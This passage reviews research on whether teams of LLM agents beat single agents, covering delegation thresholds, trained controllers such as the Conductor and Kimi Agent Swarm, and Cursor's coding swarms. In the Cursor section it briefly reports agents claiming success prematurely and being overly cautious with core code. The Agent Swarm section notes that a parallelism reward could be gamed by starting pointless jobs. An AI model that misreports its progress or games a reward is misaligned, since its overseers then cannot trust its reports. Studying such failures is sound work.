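The crossing point is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the effect could reach zero anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal scaling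 principle.

The benchmark averages don't fit the rule well either. Single agents scored between 31.8% and 34.9% on three benchmarks, so a team should have helped on all of them. A controller raised the score by 80.8% on financial questions, left it unchanged on BrowseComp-Plus and lowered it by 19.2% on Terminal-Bench. Whether a team helps seems to depend more on how well the task divides than on how well a single agent does it.

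Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on 16 combinations of a model and one of the two programming benchmarks, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, the single agent repaired 15% of the software problems and the best team repaired 40%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the single agent repaired 70% and the best team 60%. The one wrong prediction was for GPT-5, whose single agent repaired 65% and whose best team repaired 70%.

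Each of these scores comes from 20 tasks, so five percentage points is one task. Five of the 15 correct predictions depend on a difference of that size. The check also compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams did best, which favours the teams. If all five arrangements had a 30% chance of success on every task, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent about 74% of the time. The nine gains below the threshold are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The other seven pairings are more informative, because in six of them the single agent beat all four teams despite the comparison favouring the teams.

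Even those results are partly a product of the method. Suppose a single agent and a team would each complete 45% of tasks in the long run, and the team scores 45% on a sample of 20 tasks. The team will appear to gain ten points if the single agent is unlucky and scores 35% on that sample, and to lose ten if it is lucky and scores 55%. Gains will therefore seem to shrink as the single agent improves, even if they don't. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. If the true gain doesn't depend on the single agent's capability, and a share $\lambda$ of the variation in single-agent scores is real rather than luck, a graph of gains against those scores will still have a slope of $-(1-\lambda)$. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation, the team's gain will appear to fall by two points for every ten-point rise in the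 single agent's score.

### The threshold with simulated customers

Yang and Shi also tested the rule on new tasks, using a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and another language model plays the customer. The controller talked to the customer, one subordinate had sole access to the company's database, and another gave advice on company policy. Yang and Shi published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations.

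The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and company that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. In ten of those 12, the single agent scored clearly above 45%, so the rule predicts the loss. But in the two pairings where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the rule predicts that a team would help, and scores instead fell from 32.7% to 19.3% and from 34.0% to 12.0%.

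The team had a token limit of four times what the single agent had used in a fairly long conversation. Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two low-scoring pairings, one team matched the single agent's score but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored ten points lower than the single agent.

Their controller, however, never saw the definitions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that did not exist or gave the wrong details. The subordinate carried out only about 25% of its orders to change the database exactly as written, although the published plan required 90%. Giving the controller the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. The results therefore show only that the rule can fail for a badly equipped team.

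Replacing the model that played the simulated customer also changed the result of the tied pairing to a ten-point gain for the team. To keep luck from skewing the comparison, Yang and Shi also compared each gain with the same model's scores at the other two companies. The team's loss seemed to grow with capability, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out the opposite.

### How far to trust the predictions

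The full equation is supposed to predict how well a given arrangement will do. To test it, Kim and colleagues used cross-validation, which means splitting the configurations into five groups, fitting the equation to four of them, predicting the fifth, and repeating this until every group has had its turn. The result was an $R^2$ of 0.373:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared differences from the average score}}$$

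A value of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than always guessing the average score. At 0.373, the squared errors are 37.3% smaller than with that guess, but the typical error is only about 21% smaller, since $\sqrt{1-0.373} = 0.79$. If scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the equation's predictions typically miss by about 16.

The details of how agents coordinate add very little to this. A simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, had an $R^2$ of 0.360. The equation in the study's first version had an $R^2$ of 0.513 on four benchmarks, but the figure fell when Kim and colleagues added two more.

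The equation did much better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based on the model's capability alone. This is compatible with a low $R^2$, because predictions that are all 15 points too high still put the arrangements in the right order. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. The equation had already been fitted to other models' results on the same tasks, and those results gave a good indication of which arrangements suited each task.

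The equation was less accurate for newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the mixture would do best, with a score of 56%. The mixture scored between 39% and 44%, and another arrangement beat it with each model. The 87% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for tasks and models like those in the study, but a developer with a new kind of task would do better to test a single agent and a team on a sample of it.

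### Weak controllers and weak subordinates

Anthropic's tests of cheaper searchers left open whether the abilities of a controller and its subordinates multiply. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence from mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. A team led by a controller, with GPT-5 in every role, scored 34%. Using the much weaker GPT-5 nano for the subordinates lowered the score to 19%, while using it only for the controller lowered it to 21%. The corresponding scores with strong and weak Gemini models were 37%, 18% and 23%.

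A weak model in either role therefore reduced the team's score by about 40% to 50%, as expected if both roles have to go well. For the OpenAI models, a score above 6% from a team with the weak model in both roles would be evidence that the abilities multiply.

In all three model families, the stronger model was slightly more useful as a subordinate than as the controller. The difference was only two to five tasks out of 100, so it may be chance. The subordinates do the searching on this benchmark, which might also make their ability more important than it would be in a job that is hard to plan.

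### Fifty web applications

The models in that study are now several generations old, and many developers use controllers with a built-in ability to start subordinates. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested two of these controllers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on building complete web applications from a written specification. Each model attempted the same 50 applications alone and as a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. A controller could have up to five subordinates at once, and they could not start subordinates of their own.

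The applications came from a benchmark that Tran, Nashold and colleagues introduced in *Vibe Code Bench*. The best models at the time completed only 58% of the work. AI agents test each finished application by clicking through it in a browser as a user would, and the score is the share of tests it passes.

| Model and effort | Arrangement | Score | Mean cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
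| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
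| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Only the gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant, at 7.3 points (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4), and about a third fewer tests failed. The other three differences could easily be due to chance, though a real benefit is still possible. For Opus at maximum effort, the interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

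Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because each subordinate has its own copy of the specification and its own record of the work. At maximum effort, Opus's subordinates read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application and the controller read another 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

Both controllers received the same short instruction to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, then combine and check the results. They carried it out very differently. Sol's controller divided the application among parallel subordinates within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's controller usually began by writing a shared agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, each of which had to wait for the one before.

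This explains much of the difference in speed. Sol's team at maximum effort finished 1.4 times as fast as its single agent, while Opus's team took 2.3 times as long as its single agent. Even Sol's speed-up was small for a team with up to five subordinates. Under Amdahl's law, five agents would give that speed-up if only about 35% of the work could run in parallel. Time spent on coordination probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

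At medium effort, Opus's team did no better than its single agent, which had already passed 91.5% of the tests and had little room to improve. The scores therefore don't show that Opus's more careful method produces better applications. The method might be expected to help, because faults often appear where the database, the interface and the other parts meet.

### Why Sol gained from a high baseline

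Sol's single agent scored 77.6% at medium effort, so by the 45% rule a team should not have helped. The most likely reason it did is that the team spent 2.5 times as much as the single agent. Vals AI did not test a single agent with the team's budget of $3.07 per application.

Sol's other results allow a rough estimate of what it would have scored alone at the team's cost of $3.07. By itself, it scored 77.6% for $1.22 and 89.0% for $4.82. The estimate is 83.5% if its score rises linearly with spending between those points, or 85.3% if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. The team's 84.9% falls between these estimates, so a single agent might have done just as well for the same money. That would agree with Tran and Kiela's equal-budget experiments, in which teams had little or no advantage once the single agent had a large enough reasoning budget.

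The scores also measure different things. SWE-bench Verified counts a repair only if the software passes all the required tests, whereas Vals AI gives credit for each test an application passes. An application that passes 78 of 100 tests would fail a benchmark that required all of them. Sol's single agent might well have scored below 45% if only applications that worked completely had counted. Applying the 45% threshold to Vals AI's scores would therefore require a new calculation.

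Building a web application is also easier to divide among agents than crafting an item in Minecraft, and newer controllers may be better at delegating. The Vals AI results can't separate these explanations, because each of the eight set-ups ran only once per application and the study varied neither the type of task nor the way the controller delegated. Running Sol alone at an intermediate effort setting that costs about $3 would at least show how much of the gain came from the larger budget.

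For a developer who wants the best result for the money, Sol's medium-effort team makes sense mainly when time matters and $4 per application is too much. Sol working alone at maximum effort scored 4.1 points more than that team and cost $1.75 more per application, but took three times as long. Opus working alone at medium effort scored higher than either Sol team and cost less than half as much as the one with the larger budget.

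### Moving work back into one agent

If a team of agents doesn't perform well enough to justify its extra cost, a single agent can often replace it and follow the same steps. Anthropic's *Building agents* advises developers on how to make this change.

Yang and Shi compared their customer-service team with a single agent that had the same token limit. The agent followed the controller's routine of planning, checking the policy and reviewing each action before taking it, but it worked in one context, so there were no handoffs. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended successfully.

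| Company and model | Ordinary single agent | Single agent with the team's routine | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Telephone company, GPT-5 nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Moving the work into one agent recovered all of the first team's loss and more than half of the second's. Part of the improvement may come from the tool definitions, which the single agent could see and the controller could not. But on these tasks, the agent with the extra planning routine did not measurably outperform the ordinary single agent, and it used about five times as many tokens.

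Yang and Shi also cite Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), who compared automatically designed teams with a vote among five answers from a single agent. The teams mostly did worse and cost up to ten times as much. A developer deciding whether to keep a subordinate agent could therefore compare it with using the same tokens for more reasoning by the main agent, or for more attempts at the whole task.

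The examples from Kim and colleagues suggest first removing subordinates that have no information of their own. One PlanCraft agent checked an inventory everyone could see, and getting its report took more work than looking at the inventory directly. A subordinate that reads long company filings and returns the few figures the controller needs is much harder to replace, particularly if the filings would otherwise fill the controller's context window.

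## Controllers trained to direct other models

Vals AI gave two controllers the same short instruction to split up a job, and they delegated very differently. Developers who want better delegation can write longer instructions or train the controller. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

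### How the Conductor learned to delegate

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained controller that is much smaller than the models it directs. The Conductor, a project of the Japanese company Sakana AI, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). It directed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, all of which its training left unchanged.

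The Conductor answers a question by writing three lists of equal length. The first names the model for each step, the second gives that model's instructions, and the third specifies which earlier answers the model can see. For one programming problem, the Conductor instructed one model to devise an algorithm and a second, which could see the first model's answer, to implement it in Python. The lists can cover up to five steps, and the output of the last step is the final answer.

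In each round of training, the Conductor wrote 64 plans for each of four questions, and the software ran them all. A plan scored 0 if the software couldn't read its lists, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. Training then compared each plan's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other plans for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{64})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{64})}$$

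If 16 of the 64 plans give the right answer, those plans get $A = 1.73$ and the other 48 get $A = -0.58$, so training makes the successful plans more likely and the others less likely. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, that question contributes nothing to training. Training took 200 rounds, or about 51,000 plans, on questions from a set of 960.

Training gave the Conductor no information about which step of a failed plan had gone wrong, or which model was good at what. Its early plans divided the work sensibly but included no checking. Later plans used planners, verification and revision. For programming problems, it learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code. This division worked far better than the plans it had tried with GPT-5 as a planner.

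### What the Conductor added

At publication, the Conductor scored 83.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It outscored every model it directed on both. Those models could reason at length in these tests. Nielsen and colleagues also ran a restricted version, with each model's reasoning set to the minimum and its output capped at 4,096 tokens. The table compares the Conductor with the best single model on each benchmark.

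| Benchmark | Best single model, restricted | Conductor, restricted | Best single model, full reasoning | Conductor, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.7 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 37.9 |

The Conductor added less on all four benchmarks when its subordinates were stronger, whereas it should have added more if the abilities of controller and subordinates multiplied. The gain shrank partly because stronger models leave less room for improvement, but that isn't the whole reason. On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor eliminated 16% of the best model's failures in the restricted test but only 6% with full reasoning, even though GPT-5 still failed 17% of the problems. Another possible reason is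 that the Conductor, which trained with restricted subordinates, learned plans that suit models that barely reason.

The Conductor's plans averaged about three steps, so it also made more calls than a single model. In the restricted tests, giving one model extra calls helped less than using the Conductor. GPT-5 scored 57.6% on LiveCodeBench when it could revise its answer up to five times, and 57.5% without revision. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a vote among five GPT-5 answers scored 91.3% at 1.4 cents per question, while the Conductor scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents. But letting GPT-5 reason at length raised its LiveCodeBench score by 25 points, far more than the Conductor added. The most informative equal-budget comparison would therefore be with a single model that reasons for as long as the team's budget allows.

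The Conductor averaged 72.4% on the restricted tests, beating four earlier methods for combining models. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the best of those methods averaged 62.1%, which was worse than using Gemini alone (64.1%).

The Conductor's performance depended on details of its training. Its instructions included a few examples of successful plans. When those examples came from the same kinds of task as its training questions, it scored 58.3% on LiveCodeBench in the restricted test, hardly better than GPT-5 alone. With examples from other kinds of task, it scored 64.3%. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the Conductor copied the familiar examples instead of exploring other plans.

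A second, smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, learned to choose the same subordinates as the larger one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger model's better instructions. A controller's ability can therefore affect the result even when the subordinates are the same.

Single models soon overtook these scores. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4% on GPQA Diamond and Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4% on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a GPQA Diamond score of 94.6% for the company's July 2026 model. A controller can direct newer models too. Sakana AI has since built a system called Fugu on two small controllers, the Conductor and TRINITY. TRINITY gives models one of three roles at each turn.

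### Letting the controller call itself

Nielsen and colleagues trained another version of the Conductor that could name itself as a subordinate. When it did, it received its own earlier plan and the last answer, and could either return that answer or write a new plan. The Conductor's copy therefore works on the same question again, whereas the copies in Christiano's tree receive smaller questions.

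In the restricted tests, this raised the BigCodeBench score from 37.8% to 40.0% and the GPQA Diamond score from 81.3% to 82.3%, while the AIME score stayed at 66.7%. The gains amount to about three of the 148 BigCodeBench tasks and two of the 198 GPQA questions, and the new version could make almost twice as many calls. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the second plans gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini. This correction was sensible, but it did not carry over to the next question, so the Conductor's capability did not compound.

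### Rewarding useful parallel work

The Conductor's subordinates work one after another. Moonshot trained its Agent Swarm, introduced with the Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026, to save time by running subordinates in parallel. Its controller decides how many to start, what each should specialise in and when to start more.

Only the controller learns during this training. The subordinates are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the controller treats their reports much like results from a search tool. Moonshot kept them fixed because the final result is a poor guide to how well each subordinate worked, since a team can reach the right answer despite one member's mistake or fail even though most members did well. To save computation, Moonshot trained the controller first with small subordinates and then with larger ones.

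The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The main part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. With this part alone, the controller tended to end up doing everything itself, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting subordinates. But a controller could collect that reward by starting many subordinates on pointless jobs. The remaining part, $r_{\text{finish}}$, discourages this by rewarding subtasks that the subordinates complete. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counted.

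The training tasks included broad searches, work with long documents and large batches of downloads, which one agent working step by step would struggle to finish within its limits. The prompts never told the controller to delegate, but as training went on it used more subordinates in parallel and its accuracy rose.

Moonshot limited the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, which it calls critical steps. If stage $t$ of a job takes the controller $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps and subordinate $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$, then

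$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose the controller takes one step to start three subordinates, which need 10, 12 and 20 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The team takes 44 steps in total but only $1 + 20 + 1 = 22$ critical steps. Dividing the same work evenly, with 14 steps each, reduces the critical steps to 16.

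This measure tracks elapsed time rather than total computation. If the first example had ten more subordinates taking 20 steps each, the total would rise from 44 steps to 244, but the critical steps would stay at 22. The training limit therefore does little to discourage a controller from using far more computation than a single agent.

### What Agent Swarm gained

On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The advantage grew with the target. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's rose from about 0.6 to 1.6. The swarm also had a higher final score, 79.0% compared with 72.7%. (The score takes into account both how many of the required facts an agent finds and how many of its reported facts are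 right.)

On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4% and an ordinary single agent scored 60.6%, a difference of 17.8 points. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context window filled scored 74.9%, so most of the gain was available without subordinates. Moonshot describes the swarm as a form of context management, because the subordinates have separate windows. By that description, the remaining 3.5 points are a better estimate of what delegation added than the full 17.8, and some of them may come from extra computation.

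The largest relative gain was on Moonshot's own benchmark, where the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%. Moonshot designed that benchmark around very large jobs, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing over 100,000 words, so it favours teams.

Kimi's launch announcement for K2.5 gave limits of 100 subordinates and 1,500 steps. For K2.6, Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists limits of 300 subordinates and 4,000 steps but reports the same 3-to-4.5-fold reduction in critical steps on large searches. Tripling the maximum team size did not raise the reported speed-up, though a larger limit could still help with jobs too big for K2.5.

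The K2.5 results are not evidence that combined capability compounds, because they cover only one round of training, in which the controller improved and its subordinates stayed the same.

### Changing the size of controller and subordinates separately

The Agent Swarm results don't show whether a better controller needs better subordinates. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the controller and subordinates separately, using open Qwen3 models with no special training in delegation. The controller could call a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, which could not communicate with each other. The test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that often require searching the web, running code or reading a file.

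The table shows the percentage of questions that a controller with 8 billion parameters answered correctly. "Reasoning" means that the controller wrote out its thinking before it acted, but the subordinates did not.

| Controller | Subordinates of 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| With reasoning | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |

Replacing the smallest subordinates with the largest gave nine more right answers when the controller did not reason, but only one more when it did. The combined gain from reasoning and larger subordinates was therefore smaller than the sum of their separate gains. With the largest subordinates, the reasoning controller would have scored 28.4% if the gains had added, and about 39% if they had multiplied, with the ratio in the first row also holding in the second.

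One explanation is that a reasoning controller relied less on its subordinates. Across all the study's benchmarks, reasoning reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits such teams more than carrying out the plan does.

They also conclude that the controller's capacity matters most, but their results support this more for its ability to reason than for its size. When every member of the team could reason and the subordinates had 8 billion parameters, a controller with 8 billion parameters scored 24.8%, while one with 32 billion scored 21.2%. The difference of only six questions may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that a larger controller does better.

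The low scores make it hard to rule out a multiplying effect. The reasoning controller failed more than three-quarters of the questions, whatever the size of its subordinates. If most of those failures came from bad plans or from pages that the search tool couldn't find, larger subordinates had little chance to help. The study also used only 165 questions, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points.

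The subordinates also had small jobs. Each received a short task description and replied once, so it did not have to plan a search or recover from a failed one. In Kim and colleagues' mixed teams, where the subordinates were full agents, weaker ones sharply lowered the score. Developers would be sensible to use small models for simple, well-defined calls and to test them before giving them anything harder. Cursor's experiments with planners and workers are a larger example from software.

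Żywot and colleagues ask in their title whether small agents can beat one large model, and their result is also less impressive than it first seems. On GAIA, the team with an 8-billion-parameter model in every role matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent, at 23.0% each. But a single 8-billion-parameter agent with the same tools scored 21.8%, answering only two fewer questions correctly.

On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the small team scored 55%, compared with 45% for the large single agent and 40% for the small one. The reasoning controller did not call its subordinates, so they contributed nothing to this score. But the team's software kept a compact record of earlier steps, and without that record the score fell to 36.7%. The record also helps explain why the team used fewer tokens than a single agent, which had to reread its whole history at every turn. A single agent could keep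 such a record too, so the advantage comes from better memory, not delegation.

### Why laboratories train teams

Anthropic's 2025 research system depended on written rules for how many searchers to start and what to tell them. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that training would replace most such rules. It compared them to the old trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. Rules written in advance also can't cover every task, whereas a trained controller can decide how to divide a job after seeing it.

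Epoch AI expected models with this kind of training to appear within a year or two, and Agent Swarm arrived five months later. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained, among other things, to coordinate several agents. The main agent decides for itself when to start subordinates, but OpenAI still advises developers to tell the model when delegation is worth the extra tokens.

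Training may be even more necessary for teams without a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and reply, but have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting peers.

The case for using teams is weaker than the case for training them. Like Anthropic, Epoch AI attributed much of the benefit of teams to extra tokens that a single agent could not use as well. Longer context windows have since weakened that argument. Epoch AI also said that how many tasks divide into parts needing little shared context was an open problem, though it believed that most economically important tasks do.

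GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting, which runs four agents by default, has the same problem of interpretation. These are OpenAI's scores for the largest version of the model:

| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs at a command line) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

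The gains are small in points, but failures fell by 19%, 28% and 11%. OpenAI also reports that the teams reached better results in less time while using more tokens, which may be worthwhile for users who need results quickly. Only a comparison at equal token use could show whether teamwork itself raised the scores.

Training on a set of tasks can make a model better at those tasks even when it works alone, so a single agent compared with a trained team should receive the same amount of training. Comparing the trained team with one that has the same subordinates but an untrained controller would show how much the training improved delegation.

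Anthropic also plans to train teams of models. An earlier job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Agents*, focused on the software around its models, along with benchmarks and fine-tuning. A later version, *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*, is for people to build reinforcement learning environments that teach "groups of Claudes how to solve problems together efficiently". Anthropic describes this work as a new way to scale the computation a model uses while answering.

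The advertisement does not specify how Anthropic would reward efficiency. The Conductor's reward did not account for cost, and extra parallel work barely counted toward Agent Swarm's limit on critical steps. A reward that fell with every token used would favor delegating only when a subordinate could use the tokens better than the controller itself.

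## Cursor's planners and workers writing software

Agents that write a program together all change the same code, so each agent's choices affect the others' work, whereas a searcher's poor report does no damage to the other searchers' reports. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has published two large experiments with teams of agents that write software. In January 2026 it presented a web browser that its agents had built from scratch. In July, an old and a new version of its system each rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database engine, from the manual.

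### The browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began the browser as a personal project with a single agent. Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent could write good code in small pieces, but it wrote a detailed plan, lost track of it and kept reporting success far too early.

Lin then tried a group of agents with equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file, claimed a task and released the lock. But agents often failed to release it, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that another version, without locks, had a deeper problem. No agent was responsible for the whole browser, so they all avoided the hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

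Putting one agent in charge helped at first. But that agent had to plan, hand out tasks, review code and merge the results, and it began to stop at random or do the work itself. The final design therefore separates planning from execution. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and never writes code. It can create planners for parts of the goal, which can create further planners. Workers carry out single tasks and never plan. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and unexpected findings, so the planner can change course.

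In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. The system reached about 1,000 commits an hour, where a commit is a saved set of changes to the shared code. Lin removed an agent that had checked and merged the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be correct, because a single typo could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it. Small errors then got into the code, but other agents usually fixed them within a few commits.

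The agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Two days after Cursor published the code, a programmer found that none of the latest 100 commits would compile into a working program without errors (embedding-shapes, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The published version didn't compile, but earlier versions may have, since the agents made 100 commits in six minutes at their peak rate.

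Cursor soon repaired the browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports compiling it three days later and finding pages legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a garbled tab name. JavaScript, which runs most interactive features of web pages, did not work because an agent had disabled it while other agents were still writing the code to support it.

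The code was also hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates its maintainability 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm, which sells code-analysis tools, estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment and never meant people to use it.

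The critic who had tried to compile the browser then built a simpler one in three days with a single agent. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 1.6 million in Cursor's, and displayed a blog with nearly everything in place, as Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. The comparison is uneven because a skilled programmer steered the single agent throughout, nobody could redirect Cursor's agents during a run, and Cursor's browser aimed to do much more. Still, displaying ordinary pages didn't require thousands of agents or a million lines of code.

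### Small contexts or parallel work

Lin suspects, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, that a swarm benefits more from small contexts than from having many agents work at once. A single agent on a long job has to keep the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current piece in one context. It can lose track of the goal while concentrating on the piece, or do the piece badly while keeping the goal in mind. In a swarm, a planner's context never fills up with code, and a worker can use all of its context for one narrow task.

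Neither of Cursor's experiments tests this, because the agents always had small contexts and worked in parallel. A test would have to vary the two separately:

| | One agent at a time | Many agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Small contexts | Planners and workers take turns | Cursor's swarm |
| Full contexts | A single agent keeps its whole history | Every agent starts with the project's full history |

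Each arrangement should get the same number of tokens and no time limit, because parallel agents will usually finish sooner regardless of what their contexts contain. If Lin is right, planners and workers that take turns should produce a program about as good as the swarm's, and both should do better than the arrangements with full contexts. If taking turns loses most of the swarm's advantage, parallel work matters more than Lin thinks.

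Some indirect evidence supports Lin's view. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code already used subordinate agents in June 2025, but only to answer questions and never in parallel with the main agent. Yan (2025) explains in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that the benefit was keeping their investigations out of the main agent's history. On BrowseComp, Moonshot's single agent got most of the swarm's gain by discarding its history when its context window filled. Neither case involved building a large program, though.

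### Conflicting designs and other failures

Lin calls the first failure "split-brain design", in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same concept differently in different parts of the code. The old system did this when it rebuilt SQLite, and one run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the language programs use to query a database. To prevent this, Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to make sure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question.

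Even planners that know about each other can disagree and keep reversing each other's changes to the same files. Agents now record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

Workers also create merge conflicts when they edit the same file. In January, Lin thought they could resolve these themselves, but by July, Lin had found that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now resolves each conflict. It handles only conflicts, while the merging agent that Lin had removed from the browser system handled all the work. Merge failures also occurred when Anthropic had agents build a game.

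Some files receive so many small additions that they become slow to process and constantly cause conflicts. A worker can now flag such a file, and the system blocks new commits to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones.

Agents can also be too cautious about changing a program's core code, because they have learned from working on people's software to leave it alone even when it needs to change. Cursor now allows an agent to change core code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents that hit these errors read the comment and update their own parts.

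The volume of commits was a problem too. Git, the standard program for recording and merging changes to code, uses locks that let only one process at a time do certain operations. These locks rarely delay a single programmer, but they do delay hundreds of agents. Cursor wrote its own version control system, and the peak rate rose from about 1,000 commits an hour to about 1,000 a second. Every change goes through this system, so collisions show up there first, and Cursor built several of the remedies into it.

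Cursor uses several kinds of reviewer to catch the remaining errors. One reads everything the worker did, another only its output, and a third only the codebase. Some run on different models. No reviewer catches everything, but together they catch more because they tend to miss different errors. Lin suspects that review contributed a lot to the quality of the runs but doesn't give figures.

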